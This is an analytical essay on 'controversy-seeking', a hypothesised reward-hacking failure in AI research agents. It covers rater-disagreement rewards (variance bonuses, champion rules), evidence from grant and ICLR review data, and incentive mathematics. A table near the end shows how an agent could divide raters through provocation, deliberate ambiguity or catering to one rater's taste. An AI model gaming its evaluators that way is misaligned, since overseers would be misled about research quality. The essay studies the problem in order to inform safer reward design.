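# Controversy-seeking: how rewarding rater disagreement could go wrong in AI research agents

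## Why would anyone reward an AI research agent for dividing its raters?

Controversy-seeking is a possible failure of AI research agents, which are AI systems that produce research proposals or results. Developers train or select these agents using the scores that raters give their work. The raters may be human experts or models standing in for them. Some people who study research funding think that disagreement among raters can be a sign of an unusually good idea, so a developer could give an agent extra reward whenever its raters disagree. The agent might then learn to divide its raters in whatever way is easiest, which is seldom by having a good idea.

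One reason to reward disagreement is that an average score can hide strong support for a proposal. Suppose five experts score a proposal for detecting hidden goals in language models, on a scale from 1 to 9. Two think it could lead to progress on a problem that has been stuck for years, and each gives it a 9. The other three think its central assumption is false and give it 3, 2 and 2, so the average is 5. A rival proposal would repeat a known experiment on a newer model. All five experts find it sound but a little dull and give it a 6. If the budget covers one project, the rival wins. Someone who sees only the averages also can't distinguish the first proposal from one that all five experts considered middling and gave a 5.

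The three sceptics may be right. But some proposals, called *contested insights*, are sound and valuable even though competent raters disagree about them for reasons of substance. Averaging the ratings tends to obscure these proposals, and rewarding disagreement is an attempt to find them.

### From scores to training

When developers train an agent on raters' scores, the scores change how it writes future proposals, whereas a human applicant's score decides the outcome of a single proposal. The agent writes a proposal, raters score it, and a formula turns their scores into a single number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make text like the well-rewarded proposals more probable and text like the badly rewarded ones less so. Developers repeat this process, called reinforcement learning, many thousands of times.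 It reinforces whatever features the well-rewarded proposals happen to share, even if the agent doesn't understand why they scored well.

No panel of experts can read that many proposals. Developers can instead collect human scores, train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict them, and use its predictions in place of the raters. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes reward models as a way to reduce laborious human labelling, and as inherently imperfect proxies. Errors come from both the limits of human judgment and the model's own failures to generalise. A reward model that predicts only the average score leaves out how much the raters disagreed, so developers who want to reward disagreement need several models standing in for different raters, or one model that predicts the whole distribution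 of scores.

Much AI research could be evaluated without raters' opinions. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, they check hypotheses against data and mathematics against proof. In conceptual research, they have to rely on thinking about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching consensus that way much weaker. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, includes all three kinds. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, chose repairing known alignment failures as a testbed for automation partly because they could use existing public benchmarks for deception and jailbreaks to tell whether a fix works.

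Choosing what to work on has no such benchmark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) counts steering a body of research, including judging whether a direction is worth pursuing, among its "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Judging a proposal is a fuzzy task even when the experiment it describes would produce a clear numerical result, because the raters have to score the proposal before anyone has run the experiment.

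*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experts disagree at this stage by having experienced AI safety researchers score proposals that a Claude model had written. Before any discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53%, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. It reached 77% when the sample was further limited to the 92 pairs of proposals with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the resulting labels only 60% of the time, which is a reason for caution about using a model as the rater.

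Baig and colleagues filtered for agreement because a benchmark needs a right answer. A reward built with the same filter would carry no information about the proposals on which experts stay divided, which would include any contested insights. Rewarding the division itself would also be a problem, because some disagreements in their transcripts were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because one researcher had misread the proposal.

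### Three rules for the same five scores

The *mean rule* sets the reward equal to the average of the raters' scores. A *variance bonus* adds an amount to that average that grows with the spread of the scores. Spread can mean the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The two give different incentives, so the choice needs to be explicit. The *champion rule* uses the highest score as the reward, or counts one enthusiastic rater as enough for success.

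The scores for the divided proposal above have a variance of 10.8 and a standard deviation of about 3.3. Under the mean rule, it loses to the dull proposal, 5 to 6. Adding half the standard deviation as a bonus raises its score to about 6.6, while the dull proposal stays at 6 because its raters all gave it the same score. Under the champion rule, the divided proposal wins, 9 to 6.

### Where the rules come from

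People devised these rules for human applicants, to correct how public agencies pick projects. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life-science research, each member of a review panel scores an application. The agency averages the scores and funds applications from best to worst until the money runs out, departing from that order about 5% of the time. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that the average cannot reflect how strongly any one reviewer felt.

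The plainest proposal for rewarding spread is a one-page note by two physicists, *A dispersion-driven method for grant and proposal allocation* (Mirabal and Contreras, 2012). It would give 80% of the funds to the proposals with the highest average grades and the other 20% to those with the highest standard deviations. Mirabal and Contreras give the example of Fritz Zwicky, who had gathered evidence for dark matter by 1933, some four decades before the idea was broadly accepted. They imagine a modern panel in which at least one reviewer calls Zwicky's findings extraordinary, but several give low grades and the proposal fails in the first round. They wrote that better odds for innovative proposals might give applicants more incentive to be creative, but they did not discuss other ways applicants might raise the standard deviation of their grades.

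Carson and colleagues then tested whether working scientists would want such a rule. In their main experiment, 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants ranked sets of four projects. Each project had a title, an abstract and thirty randomly assigned reviewer scores. The scientists favored projects with higher average scores, but unlike the NIH's rule, they also favored projects whose scores varied more. A rise of one standard deviation in a project's average score made a scientist 18 percentage points more likely to choose it, and a rise of one standard deviation in the variance of its scores added 1.8 percentage points. The scientists would accept an average score 0.1 lower in return for one more unit of variance. At that rate, the variance of the divided proposal above would make up for an average about 1.1 points lower, barely enough to rank it above its rival.

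Scientists whose own work was close to a project had the strongest preference for disagreement, which is encouraging because they were best placed to understand the project. Scientists gave no extra credit for scores that split into two camps beyond the credit they gave for variance. But because the scores were random, the disagreement carried no information about the projects. The experiment therefore measured what scientists believe about disagreement without testing whether that belief is true.

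The champion rule is similar to the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a Danish private foundation, has given each reviewer in one programme a "decisive vote" that guarantees funding for one proposal per round. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, notes that the published study of the programme relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees perceive risk, so it cannot show whether the vote leads to better projects being funded.

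American policy has moved the same way. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to "trial the use of Golden Tickets to make bolder bets on novel ideas", according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). In July, the White House science office (OSTP) recommended the tickets to federal agencies generally in *A New Golden Age* (2026). *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) says the OSTP report describes a pilot already under way in NSF's technology directorate. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) observes that few projects in any call will owe their funding to a ticket, so a funder may need many years to collect enough cases for a statistical evaluation.

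A golden ticket is also much more restricted than a champion rule in training. The reviewer has one ticket per call, risks some reputation by using it, and may have to justify the choice in writing. A training formula that takes the highest score gives every proposal the score of its most enthusiastic rater.

### Is disagreement a good sign?

Wang has the most direct evidence on whether these rules find better work. Tests on funded projects miss the relevant cases, because a proposal with one admirer and several detractors usually gets no funding and so produces no results to measure. Wang therefore used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted papers. Wang took 10,625 rejected submissions from 2017 to 2024 and identified which ones each rule would have accepted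 if the conference had added places equal to 10% of that year's acceptances. Wang then checked how those papers ranked in citations two years later and compared the results with a lottery over the same rejected papers.

| Rule for picking among rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest panel mean | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
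| Highest score variance | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Strongest lone supporter | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |
| Highest single score, adjusted for the panel mean | −1.29 | −3.42 to 1.23 |

Ranking by panel mean beat ranking by lone supporter by 7.75 points, and neither of the disagreement rules clearly beat the lottery in the full sample. Variance did beat it in some subsets, including papers followed for three years, but Wang treats those results as exploratory. The advantage of ranking by the raw highest score disappears after adjusting for the average, seemingly because papers with one very high score tend to have higher scores overall. Similarly, in 698 matched pairs with equal panel means, having at least one reviewer above the estimated acceptance bar made almost no difference to later citations.

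The lone-supporter measure is narrow. It ranks papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the panel mean and the number of reviewers, so a proposal with two enthusiasts, like the one at the start, would rank low. Wang could also trace citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers, and reviewers of a finished paper can see results, which reviewers of a proposal can't. Other evidence on the link between disagreement and quality is mixed. Wang cites Xie and colleagues (2024), who found that papers with inconsistent reviews at the same conference gathered more citations, and Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), who found that reviewers at 49 journals disagreed about equally over novel and less novel work.

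The more serious limit is the choice of outcome. Advocates of golden tickets want rare breakthroughs, and a rule that selects ninety-nine failures and one transformative result can have a poor average. Wang points out that finding no effect on the average does not rule out an effect on the tail. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, comes closer to the right outcome, using 36,113 ICLR submissions and a measure of how far a paper redirected the work that followed it. Neither the average score nor the variance of the scores tracked that measure, with correlations no larger than 0.005 in either direction. This result weakens the case for a variance bonus, but it also shows no advantage for the mean rule on the outcome its critics care about most.

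The best evidence on the other side comes from ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, where programme directors see outside reviews but need not follow them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined proposals from 2009 to 2015. The directors were more likely to select a proposal when its reviewers disagreed, particularly if at least one reviewer championed it. About half of the projects they funded had low review scores, and on short-term measures these low-scoring projects did as well on average as the rest.

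That supports paying attention to disagreement, but it is weaker support for rewarding it by formula, because a variance bonus uses only the scores. ARPA-E's directors are technical experts who read the proposal, the reviews and the applicant's reply before deciding, so they can tell a dispute about physics from a badly written page. Conference committees seem to use similar discretion, to a lesser extent. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that disagreement was associated with slightly higher acceptance among low-scoring papers and slightly lower acceptance among borderline ones.

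### Selecting with a rule and training on it

All of this evidence, favourable and unfavourable, is about a rule applied once to work written without it in mind. Researchers who submitted to ICLR wanted their papers accepted, which required reviewers to like them. If reviewers disagreed about some papers, that was a by-product of what the researchers had to say and how well they said it. A rule that picks the most divisive of these papers may choose badly, but it has no effect on how they were written.

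Training changes the mix of proposals an agent produces. Suppose that in the first round a tenth of its most divisive proposals are contested insights, and the rest divide their raters through vagueness or a provocative claim. The variance bonus rewards them all alike, so the update makes all of them more probable. In later rounds the agent produces more of whichever kind it can write most reliably, and nothing in the reward preserves the original one-in-ten rate. So even if Wang had found that variance picks out excellent papers, that would not have shown that variance is safe to train on.

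Human applicants also adapt to scoring rules, so they differ from agents partly in degree. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, studied an NSF pilot in which applicants reviewed one another and improved their own chances by ranking proposals as the rest of the group did. They describe how such a rule could discourage reviewers from backing risky work and so lead applicants to submit more conservative proposals. Rewarding spread would push in the opposite direction. But an applicant learns from a few decisions a year, has a reputation to protect, and must eventually do the project. An agent in training gets a reward for every proposal it writes, and unless the developers add a penalty to that reward, it loses nothing by writing a proposal that would have failed.

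*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on a reward without achieving what its designers meant it to measure. UK AISI calls it well documented in coding tasks, where the designers can at least run the program to check the result. In controversy-seeking, the form it would take here, the agent produces rater disagreement because disagreement is rewarded, without the insight that the disagreement was supposed to indicate. Scores of 9, 9, 3, 2 and 2 may come from a real dispute about a new idea, or from an ambiguous paragraph that two raters read generously and three did not. The reward is the same in both cases, but the ambiguous paragraph is much easier to write again.

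## How much do variance bonuses and champion rules pay for disagreement?

Three invented proposals show how each rule treats disagreement. Five raters score each proposal, this time from 1 to 10. Proposal A is solid work that nobody finds exciting. Proposal B is an insight that three raters admire and two reject. Proposal C is a provocative, sweeping claim that thrills two raters and seems empty to the other three.

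| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, solid | 7, 7, 7, 6, 8 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| B, contested insight | 9, 9, 8, 3, 4 | 6.6 | 2.58 | 6.64 |
| C, provocation | 10, 9, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 3.69 | 13.6 |

Real panels usually fall between A and B. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) reports an average standard deviation of 0.132 among the scores for each ICLR 2025 paper, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 1.2 points on the scale used here. But wide gaps are common. In 51.7% of the 19,433 ICLR 2026 papers covered by *DeepInstructor* (2026), the highest and lowest scores were at least 4 points apart. The gap is 6 points for B and 8 for C.

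### Choosing the size of the bonus

The simplest variance bonus sets the reward to the mean plus λ times the standard deviation, where the developers choose λ (lambda). Setting λ to zero gives the mean rule. A divisive proposal outscores a calmer one when λ times its extra standard deviation more than makes up for its lower mean. B's mean is 0.4 below A's and its standard deviation is 1.95 higher, so B outscores A when λ exceeds 0.4/1.95, or about 0.21. By the same calculation, C outscores A when λ exceeds about 0.65 and outscores B when λ exceeds about 1.44.

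| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule (λ = 0) | 7 | 6.6 | 5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 7.32 | 7.89 | 6.84 |
| λ = 1 | 7.63 | 9.18 | 8.69 |
| λ = 2 | 8.26 | 11.75 | 12.38 |
| Champion rule | 8 | 9 | 10 |

B scores highest for any λ between 0.21 and 1.44, but for training the more important limit is probably 0.65. Training algorithms commonly reinforce whatever scores above the agent's recent average. If contested insights are rare, that average comes mostly from proposals like A and C. When λ is above 0.65, C scores higher than A, so provocations become more probable, even though B would have outscored both if the agent had written it.

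If the bonus uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, B passes A at a λ of about 0.064, C passes A at 0.15, and C passes B at 0.23. Squaring the distances gives extreme scores more weight, which favors C and narrows the range of λ in which B wins. A λ of 0.5 is fairly mild when it multiplies the standard deviation, but when it multiplies the variance, C gets 11.8, B 9.9 and A 7.2.

Existing practice gives some idea of which values of λ people would choose. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) fitted a model of acceptance to 28,476 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. One extra point of standard deviation lowered a paper's chance of acceptance about as much as losing 0.04 points of mean, so the conference behaved as if λ were about −0.04. Even a small positive bonus would reverse current practice. Biomedical scientists surveyed by Carson and colleagues were willing to trade 0.1 points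 of mean for one unit of variance. On the present scale, that ranks B first with 7.26, A second with 7.04, and C last with 6.36, which is the order an advocate of these rules would want. Mirabal and Contreras would award part of the budget by standard deviation alone, which is equivalent to an infinite λ and puts C first.

### Paying for opponents

Suppose all five raters give a proposal a 10. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is zero, so the reward is 10 for any λ. If one rater instead gives the same proposal a 1, the mean drops to 8.2 but the standard deviation rises to 3.6, so at λ = 1 the reward rises to 11.8.

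Conference committees seem to penalize disagreement instead. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* found that among ICLR papers with an average score above 6, scores varied more for rejected papers than for accepted ones. This suggests that one very negative review can get a paper rejected even when the other reviewers liked it.

The odd result comes from the weight the formula gives each rater. If one rater's score rises by a small amount, the reward changes by (1 + λz)/n times that amount, where n is the number of raters and z is how many standard deviations that rater's score is above the mean (negative if below). Under the mean rule, every rater has a weight of 1/n. A variance bonus gives enthusiasts more weight and sceptics less, and the weight becomes negative for any rater more than 1/λ standard deviations below the mean.

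At λ = 1, both of B's sceptics are past that point, one by a good margin and the other barely. If the agent revises B to answer their objections and both raise their scores to 7, the scores become 9, 9, 8, 7 and 7. The mean is then 8, but the reward falls from 9.18 to 8.89. If the revision instead annoys the sceptics and both lower their scores to 1, the reward rises to 9.37 even though the mean falls to 5.6. So the bonus can discourage a researcher with a contested insight from trying to persuade people, which is what they ought to do next.

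A small enough λ prevents this. No score in a panel of n can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations below the mean, so losing points from a rater can raise the reward only if λ exceeds 1/√(n − 1). That limit is 0.5 for five raters, 0.33 for ten and 0.1 for about a hundred. Adding raters is usually a safeguard, but here it makes the problem worse, because one low score lowers the mean by less relative to the standard deviation it adds. If one rater in a hundred gives a 1 and the rest give 10, the mean is 0.09 points lower and the standard deviation 0.9 points higher than if all had given 10.

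For a very large panel it is possible to work out which scores earn the most. At any given mean, the spread is greatest when every score is at one end of the scale, so only tens and ones need considering. If p is the share of tens, the mean is 1 + 9p and the standard deviation is 9√(p(1 − p)), so

reward = 1 + 9[p + λ√(p(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best-paid share:

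p = ½[1 + 1/√(1 + λ²)].

This share is about 95% at λ = 0.5, 85% at λ = 1 and 72% at λ = 2, and it approaches 50% as λ grows. In a large enough panel, some opposition increases the reward for any positive λ. If the bonus is on the variance instead, unanimous tens on this scale get the highest reward until λ exceeds 1/9 (about 0.11), so the scientists' rate of 0.1 would be just inside the limit.

At λ = 1, a proposal scores highest when about 85% of raters give it a 10 and the rest give it a 1, so the agent still benefits from pleasing most raters. Proposal C, for example, would score much higher if it won over one of its three opponents. But very few proposals get a 10 from 85% of experts, and an agent that can't write one can still score well by dividing raters. In a large panel at λ = 1, half tens and half ones score exactly 10, the same as unanimous tens. Even a proposal that gets a 10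 from 29% of raters and a 1 from the other 71% scores as high as the solid proposal A.

### The hidden bonus in the champion rule

The champion rule has no λ to set and no explicit bonus for spread, but it still rewards spread. It ranks C first because C's highest rating is 10 and B's is 9.

Suppose the raters' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The highest of k scores falls below some value only if all k of them do. As Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, the probability of that is the single-score probability raised to the power k. Working out the average from there gives

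expected highest score = mean + c × standard deviation,

where c depends only on the number of raters. It is about 0.85 for three raters, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The figures come from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, who were explaining why decision makers who pick the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed. The highest estimate is usually high partly by luck. The same is true of the most enthusiastic rater's score.

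With five raters, the champion rule behaves on average like a variance bonus with a λ of 1.16. A proposal with an average appeal of 6 would receive a reward of about 7.2 if its scores had a standard deviation of 1, and about 8.3 if the standard deviation were 2. Adding raters increases this hidden bonus for spread, whereas under the mean rule it makes the reward more reliable.

The normal distribution is only a convenient assumption, and *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives the largest possible values of c for other cases. For five raters whose scores are drawn independently from the same distribution, c can't exceed 1.33, whatever the distribution's shape. If the scores can depend on one another in any way, the limit is 2. Positive correlation usually lowers c, because raters who like the same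 things give a proposal fewer separate chances to get a high score. Scores from reward models built on the same base model might well be positively correlated.

c can also be close to zero. If nine raters in ten would give a proposal a 9 and the tenth would give it a 1, the standard deviation is 2.4, but the highest of five scores is almost always 9, only 0.8 above the mean. The champion rule rewards this kind of spread very little because it comes from an opponent.

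Suppose a champion rule requires only one enthusiast, and each of five raters independently has a 20% chance of loving a proposal. The chance that none do is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the proposal succeeds 67% of the time. With ten raters, it succeeds 89% of the time. Among the rejected ICLR papers that Wang studied, 61.9% had at least one reviewer whose score was at or above the estimated bar for acceptance. Four independent reviewers would produce that rate if each had about a 21% chance of scoring that high. Champions were rarer in the Swiss funding call that Wang also cites, where 22% of the unfunded proposals had one.

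This version also gives an agent little reason to widen a proposal's appeal. Raising each rater's chance of loving it from 20% to 60% triples the expected number who love it, but raises the success rate only from 67% to 99%. If the same five raters judge everything, the agent could do even better by learning what one of them reliably loves.

The two rules therefore create different incentives. A variance bonus rises when a supporter becomes more enthusiastic, and can also rise when an opponent becomes more hostile. Wang points out that variance treats one strong supporter like one strong detractor, since scores of 9, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 have the same spread. Under the champion rule, opponents' scores don't affect the reward, so C would still earn 10 whether its three detractors gave it ones or eights. An agent trained on the champion rule has no reason to seek opponents, avoid them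 or learn from them.

The champion rule therefore looks like the safer of the two, but its results depend heavily on who happens to be on the panel. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) tested several scoring rules on 119 proposals for telescope time, each with six to eight scores. It randomly split each proposal's scores into two halves, ranked all the proposals using each half, and measured how far the two rankings disagreed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). Ranking by the mean gave a distance of 0.364, and ranking by the highest score gave 0.409. Two unrelated rankings would be about 0.5 apart, so neither rule is very reproducible, and the champion rule is the worse of the two. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) studies a related problem, which is how to allocate variance among several random quantities so that the largest is as large as possible on average. Quantities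 with little variance of their own can add very little. For a champion rule, this means the raters worth targeting are those whose reactions are hard to predict.

Even the mean rule can reward spread in scores if only the top proposals are rewarded. If a proposal's scores average 6 in the long run and it needs a panel average of 7 to win, it has about a 1% chance with five raters and a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 3, it has about a 23% chance. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated a version of this with 25 proposals, seven reviewers for each, and funding for the top 15%. When they split the reviewers of a single proposal into two camps, a weak proposal became more likely to get funding and a strong one became less likely. An agent whose reward is the average score doesn't benefit this way, because its lucky and unlucky panels cancel out. But the effect would return if the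 developers trained only on the agent's best-scoring proposals.

### Where the spread comes from

The analysis so far has used only the scores, but raters who give a proposal 9, 9, 8, 3 and 4 may have any of four quite different reasons for disagreeing.

Five raters may score a proposal differently because they disagree on substance. They all understand the same claim but disagree about whether it is true or how much would follow from it. Evidence could in principle settle this kind of disagreement, which is the kind a variance bonus is meant to find. The raters may also differ in taste, agreeing about what the proposal would achieve while some care more about novelty and others about rigour. They may have read the text differently and so, in effect, scored different proposals. Some disagreement may also be random error, because a tired or rushed rater would have given another score on another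 day.

Taste probably explains much of the disagreement between raters. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. Differences in how severe the experts were and how much weight they gave to features such as novelty or technical advance accounted for 61% of the variance in the ratings. The papers and the journals they appeared in accounted for 7%. When the researchers shuffled the features at random among the ratings, the part due to personal weighting fell from 49% to 0.6%, so the preferences were real and stable. The experts had chosen which papers to recommend, so the data included few bad papers, which makes the papers' share of the variance smaller than it would be among ordinary submissions.

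For ordinary submissions, the variance in scores splits more evenly between paper and reviewer. According to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, found that about half the variance in 2014 came from the paper and half from the reviewer. The reviewer's half could reflect effort, expertise or a real difference of perspective. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, blame the subjectivity of reviewers' scores for the committees' inconsistent decisions. Huang estimates that paper quality explains between 38% and 58% of the variance at ICLR, depending on the year. Quality raises or lowers all the scores on a panel together, so the spread within a panel comes from the remaining variance.

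The best evidence on different readings and random error comes from people who label text for language models. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted cases in which labellers disagreed about which of two answers was better. One common cause was that the request had more than one valid interpretation and each answer addressed a different one. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than a hundred works on such disagreement and cites a finding that labellers are inconsistent about 25% of the time. None of these studies measures all four sources for research proposals, so nobody yet knows how much of a typical spread is substantive disagreement.

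The formula can't say either. If the four sources are independent of one another, their variances add up:

total variance = substance + taste + reading + error.

Of B's variance of 6.64, 5 could come from disagreement about substance and 1.64 from everything else, or the reverse. At λ = 1, B scores 9.18 either way.

### Why an optimizer raises the cheapest source

An agent in training learns only from the parts of the spread in ratings that its writing can change. A rater who is always harsh adds to the spread of every proposal, so the agent learns nothing from that. But the agent can increase the spread by choosing topics on which tastes differ, phrasing a claim so that people read it in two ways, or having an original idea.

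Because the variances add up, one more unit of variance adds the same reward whatever its source, about 0.19 points for B at λ = 1. The sources differ in how much they lower the proposal's mean and how often the agent fails to produce the effect. Training increases whichever source adds the most variance relative to these two drawbacks.

The risk of failure can make provocation a better choice than trying for a contested insight. Suppose the agent can write a provocation like C whenever it likes, but when it tries for an insight and fails, all five raters see the flaw and give the proposal a 4. At λ = 1, C earns a reward of 8.69 every time, while trying for an insight earns 9.18 when it works and 4 when it doesn't. Trying for an insight therefore has the higher expected reward only if the agent succeeds more than about 91% of the time. Under a champion rule it never does, since C earns 10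 and even a successful insight like B earns only 9.

Disagreement about substance also tends to shrink as the work improves, because a better argument or a preliminary result will persuade some sceptics and narrow the spread of ratings. Differences of taste don't shrink this way, since an experiment won't make someone care more about novelty.

The argument rests on assumptions that may not hold. The least certain is that the agent can reliably divide raters with little effort and keep some of them enthusiastic. If every expert marks down a vague or provocative proposal, its mean falls and there is no spread to offset the drop. Raters who were impressed by the first few provocations may tire of them, and C's scores might then settle at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The calculations also assume that the reward has no other terms. Caps on the bonus, quality floors and rules that require several champions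 would all change the results.

The result also weakens when failure lowers the score less. If failed attempts at an insight were rated like the solid proposal A instead of receiving all fours, the success rate needed to beat C at λ = 1 would drop from 91% to about 68%. An agent that can reach that rate has no reason to prefer provocation, since insight is its easiest way to produce disagreement. Rewarding disagreement would then work much as its advocates hope.

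Finally, λ may be small. At λ = 0.5, C earns less than A, and with five raters an agent can't gain by lowering any rater's score. But provocation can still be rewarded. A proposal milder than C, with scores of 10, 9, 4, 4 and 4, would earn 7.56, more than A's 7.32. A small λ also encourages insight less. If a failed attempt gets a four from every rater, an agent at λ = 0.5 has to succeed about 85% of the time before trying for a contested insight beats writing another solid proposal, compared with about 70% at λ = 1.

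## What could an agent write to divide its raters without having an insight?

The calculations so far assume that an agent can easily and reliably divide experts while keeping some of them enthusiastic. It could try this in at least four ways. It could take a side in a dispute that already splits the field, make a claim so sweeping that it excites some raters and annoys others, write so vaguely that raters imagine different proposals, or cater to the preferences of a single rater.

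The table shows what each might look like in a proposal about detecting hidden goals in language models, the topic of the opening example. The first row is a contested insight, and the others are imitations of one.

| Version | What the agent writes | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Contested insight | A model with a hidden goal must keep checking whether it is safe to act on it. We will look for that check instead of the goal, using models in which we have planted goals, then try the detector on another team's models. If it does no better than chance there, the idea is wrong. | Substance |
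| Taking a side | Only a model's internal activity can reveal a hidden goal; testing its behaviour never will. We will apply existing tools for reading that activity to three newer models. | Substance or taste, both older than the proposal |
| Provocation | Hidden goals are a myth created by the tests that claim to find them. We will re-examine two famous examples and show that this whole line of research should stop. | Taste for bold claims |
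| Ambiguity | We will find the point at which a model's goals separate from its objectives, and use that separation to reveal what evaluation leaves hidden. | Different readings |
| One rater's taste | We will repeat the standard detection experiment and draw every step as a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. (One rater has spent a career on causal graphs.) | Taste |

Supporters of the insight think any model hiding a goal has to make such a check. Sceptics think each model might do it differently, or that planted goals are too unlike goals that arise by accident. Both groups understand the claim the same way, and the test on another team's models would give some evidence about who is right. The field would learn very little from the other four projects, however they scored.

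### Taking a side in an old dispute

Raters who already believe that researchers must look inside a model will probably like the version that takes a side, and raters who prefer behavioural tests probably won't. Their disagreement may be entirely substantive, so even a bonus that somehow counted only substantive disagreement would reward it. But the dispute existed before the proposal, which does nothing to settle it.

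Under a variance bonus, an agent can raise its reward by taking a side even when most raters disagree with it. Suppose a neutral version gets a 6 from all five raters, and taking a side moves supporters to 8 and opponents to 4. If the reward is the mean plus λ times the standard deviation, with λ = 1, the agent gets about 8.4 when three raters agree with it, 7.6 when two do, and 6.4 when only one does. All three are higher than the neutral version's 6. If the reward were the mean alone, taking a side would raise it only when a majority agreed.

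Scientists seem to favour work that resembles their own. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge ideas that 26 language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering each idea's novelty, its feasibility, its probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it. Resemblance to the scientist's own hypotheses was the strongest predictor of willingness to adopt an idea. Willingness was 1.28 points higher on a nine-point scale for complete resemblance than for none, after adjusting for how the scientist rated the idea's quality. Scientists also rated similar ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel.

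Real ideas differ by much less than that full range, so the typical effect is smaller. Bao and colleagues did not observe a panel splitting over one idea, because each scientist rated ideas drawn from their own paper. But if members of rival camps each favour work that resembles their own, a proposal in one camp's style should divide them.

The scientists' willingness to adopt the ideas also varied with field and seniority. It was about 8% higher in medicine than in social science, but the gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for senior social scientists being especially sceptical. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, though they rated the ideas' quality no lower than others did. Differences in what raters value are more useful to an agent seeking disagreement than differences in how harshly they judge. Biologists and medical researchers gave more weight than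 social scientists to whether an idea was probably true, so an improbable idea should lose more support among them.

In a smaller study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score the same 360 language-model answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales and began with a 90-minute session to align their standards, but only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. In interviews, one psychiatrist described looking first for anything that could hurt the user, another described asking whether the answer would lead the person to seek help, and the third described putting most weight on cultural context.

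The topic affected how far apart the three psychiatrists' scores were. Their scores were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. A panel of three is too small to show how common such divides are, and alignment researchers may differ less. But the result suggests that an agent could widen disagreement just by choosing what to write about.

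### Provocation

The classic account of why bold claims attract readers is a sociology paper, *That's Interesting!* (Davis, 1971). Davis argued that theorists become famous because their theories are interesting, whether or not the theories are true. He examined well-known social theories and concluded that each denied something its audience took for granted, in the form "What seems to be X is in reality non-X". Claims that confirmed what the audience already believed struck them as obvious. An interesting theory could stay interesting even after someone had refuted it.

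Davis sorted such claims into twelve categories and hoped that researchers could learn to produce interesting theories deliberately. He also described the usual way of presenting one: state what the field assumes, deny it, offer proof, and explain how researchers should change what they do. A language model could easily follow every step except the proof. The provocative version in the table follows most of the recipe, but it contains only a promise of proof.

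Provocation can divide a panel because, as Davis pointed out, different audiences start from different assumptions. A rater who has never doubted that hidden goals exist may be startled by the claim that they don't, while one who has heard that claim many times may find it stale. But Davis chose theories that had already circulated widely, so his sample left out provocative claims that nobody took seriously. He also didn't try to measure how interesting each theory was. His essay is therefore better evidence about what gets attention than about what experts score highly.

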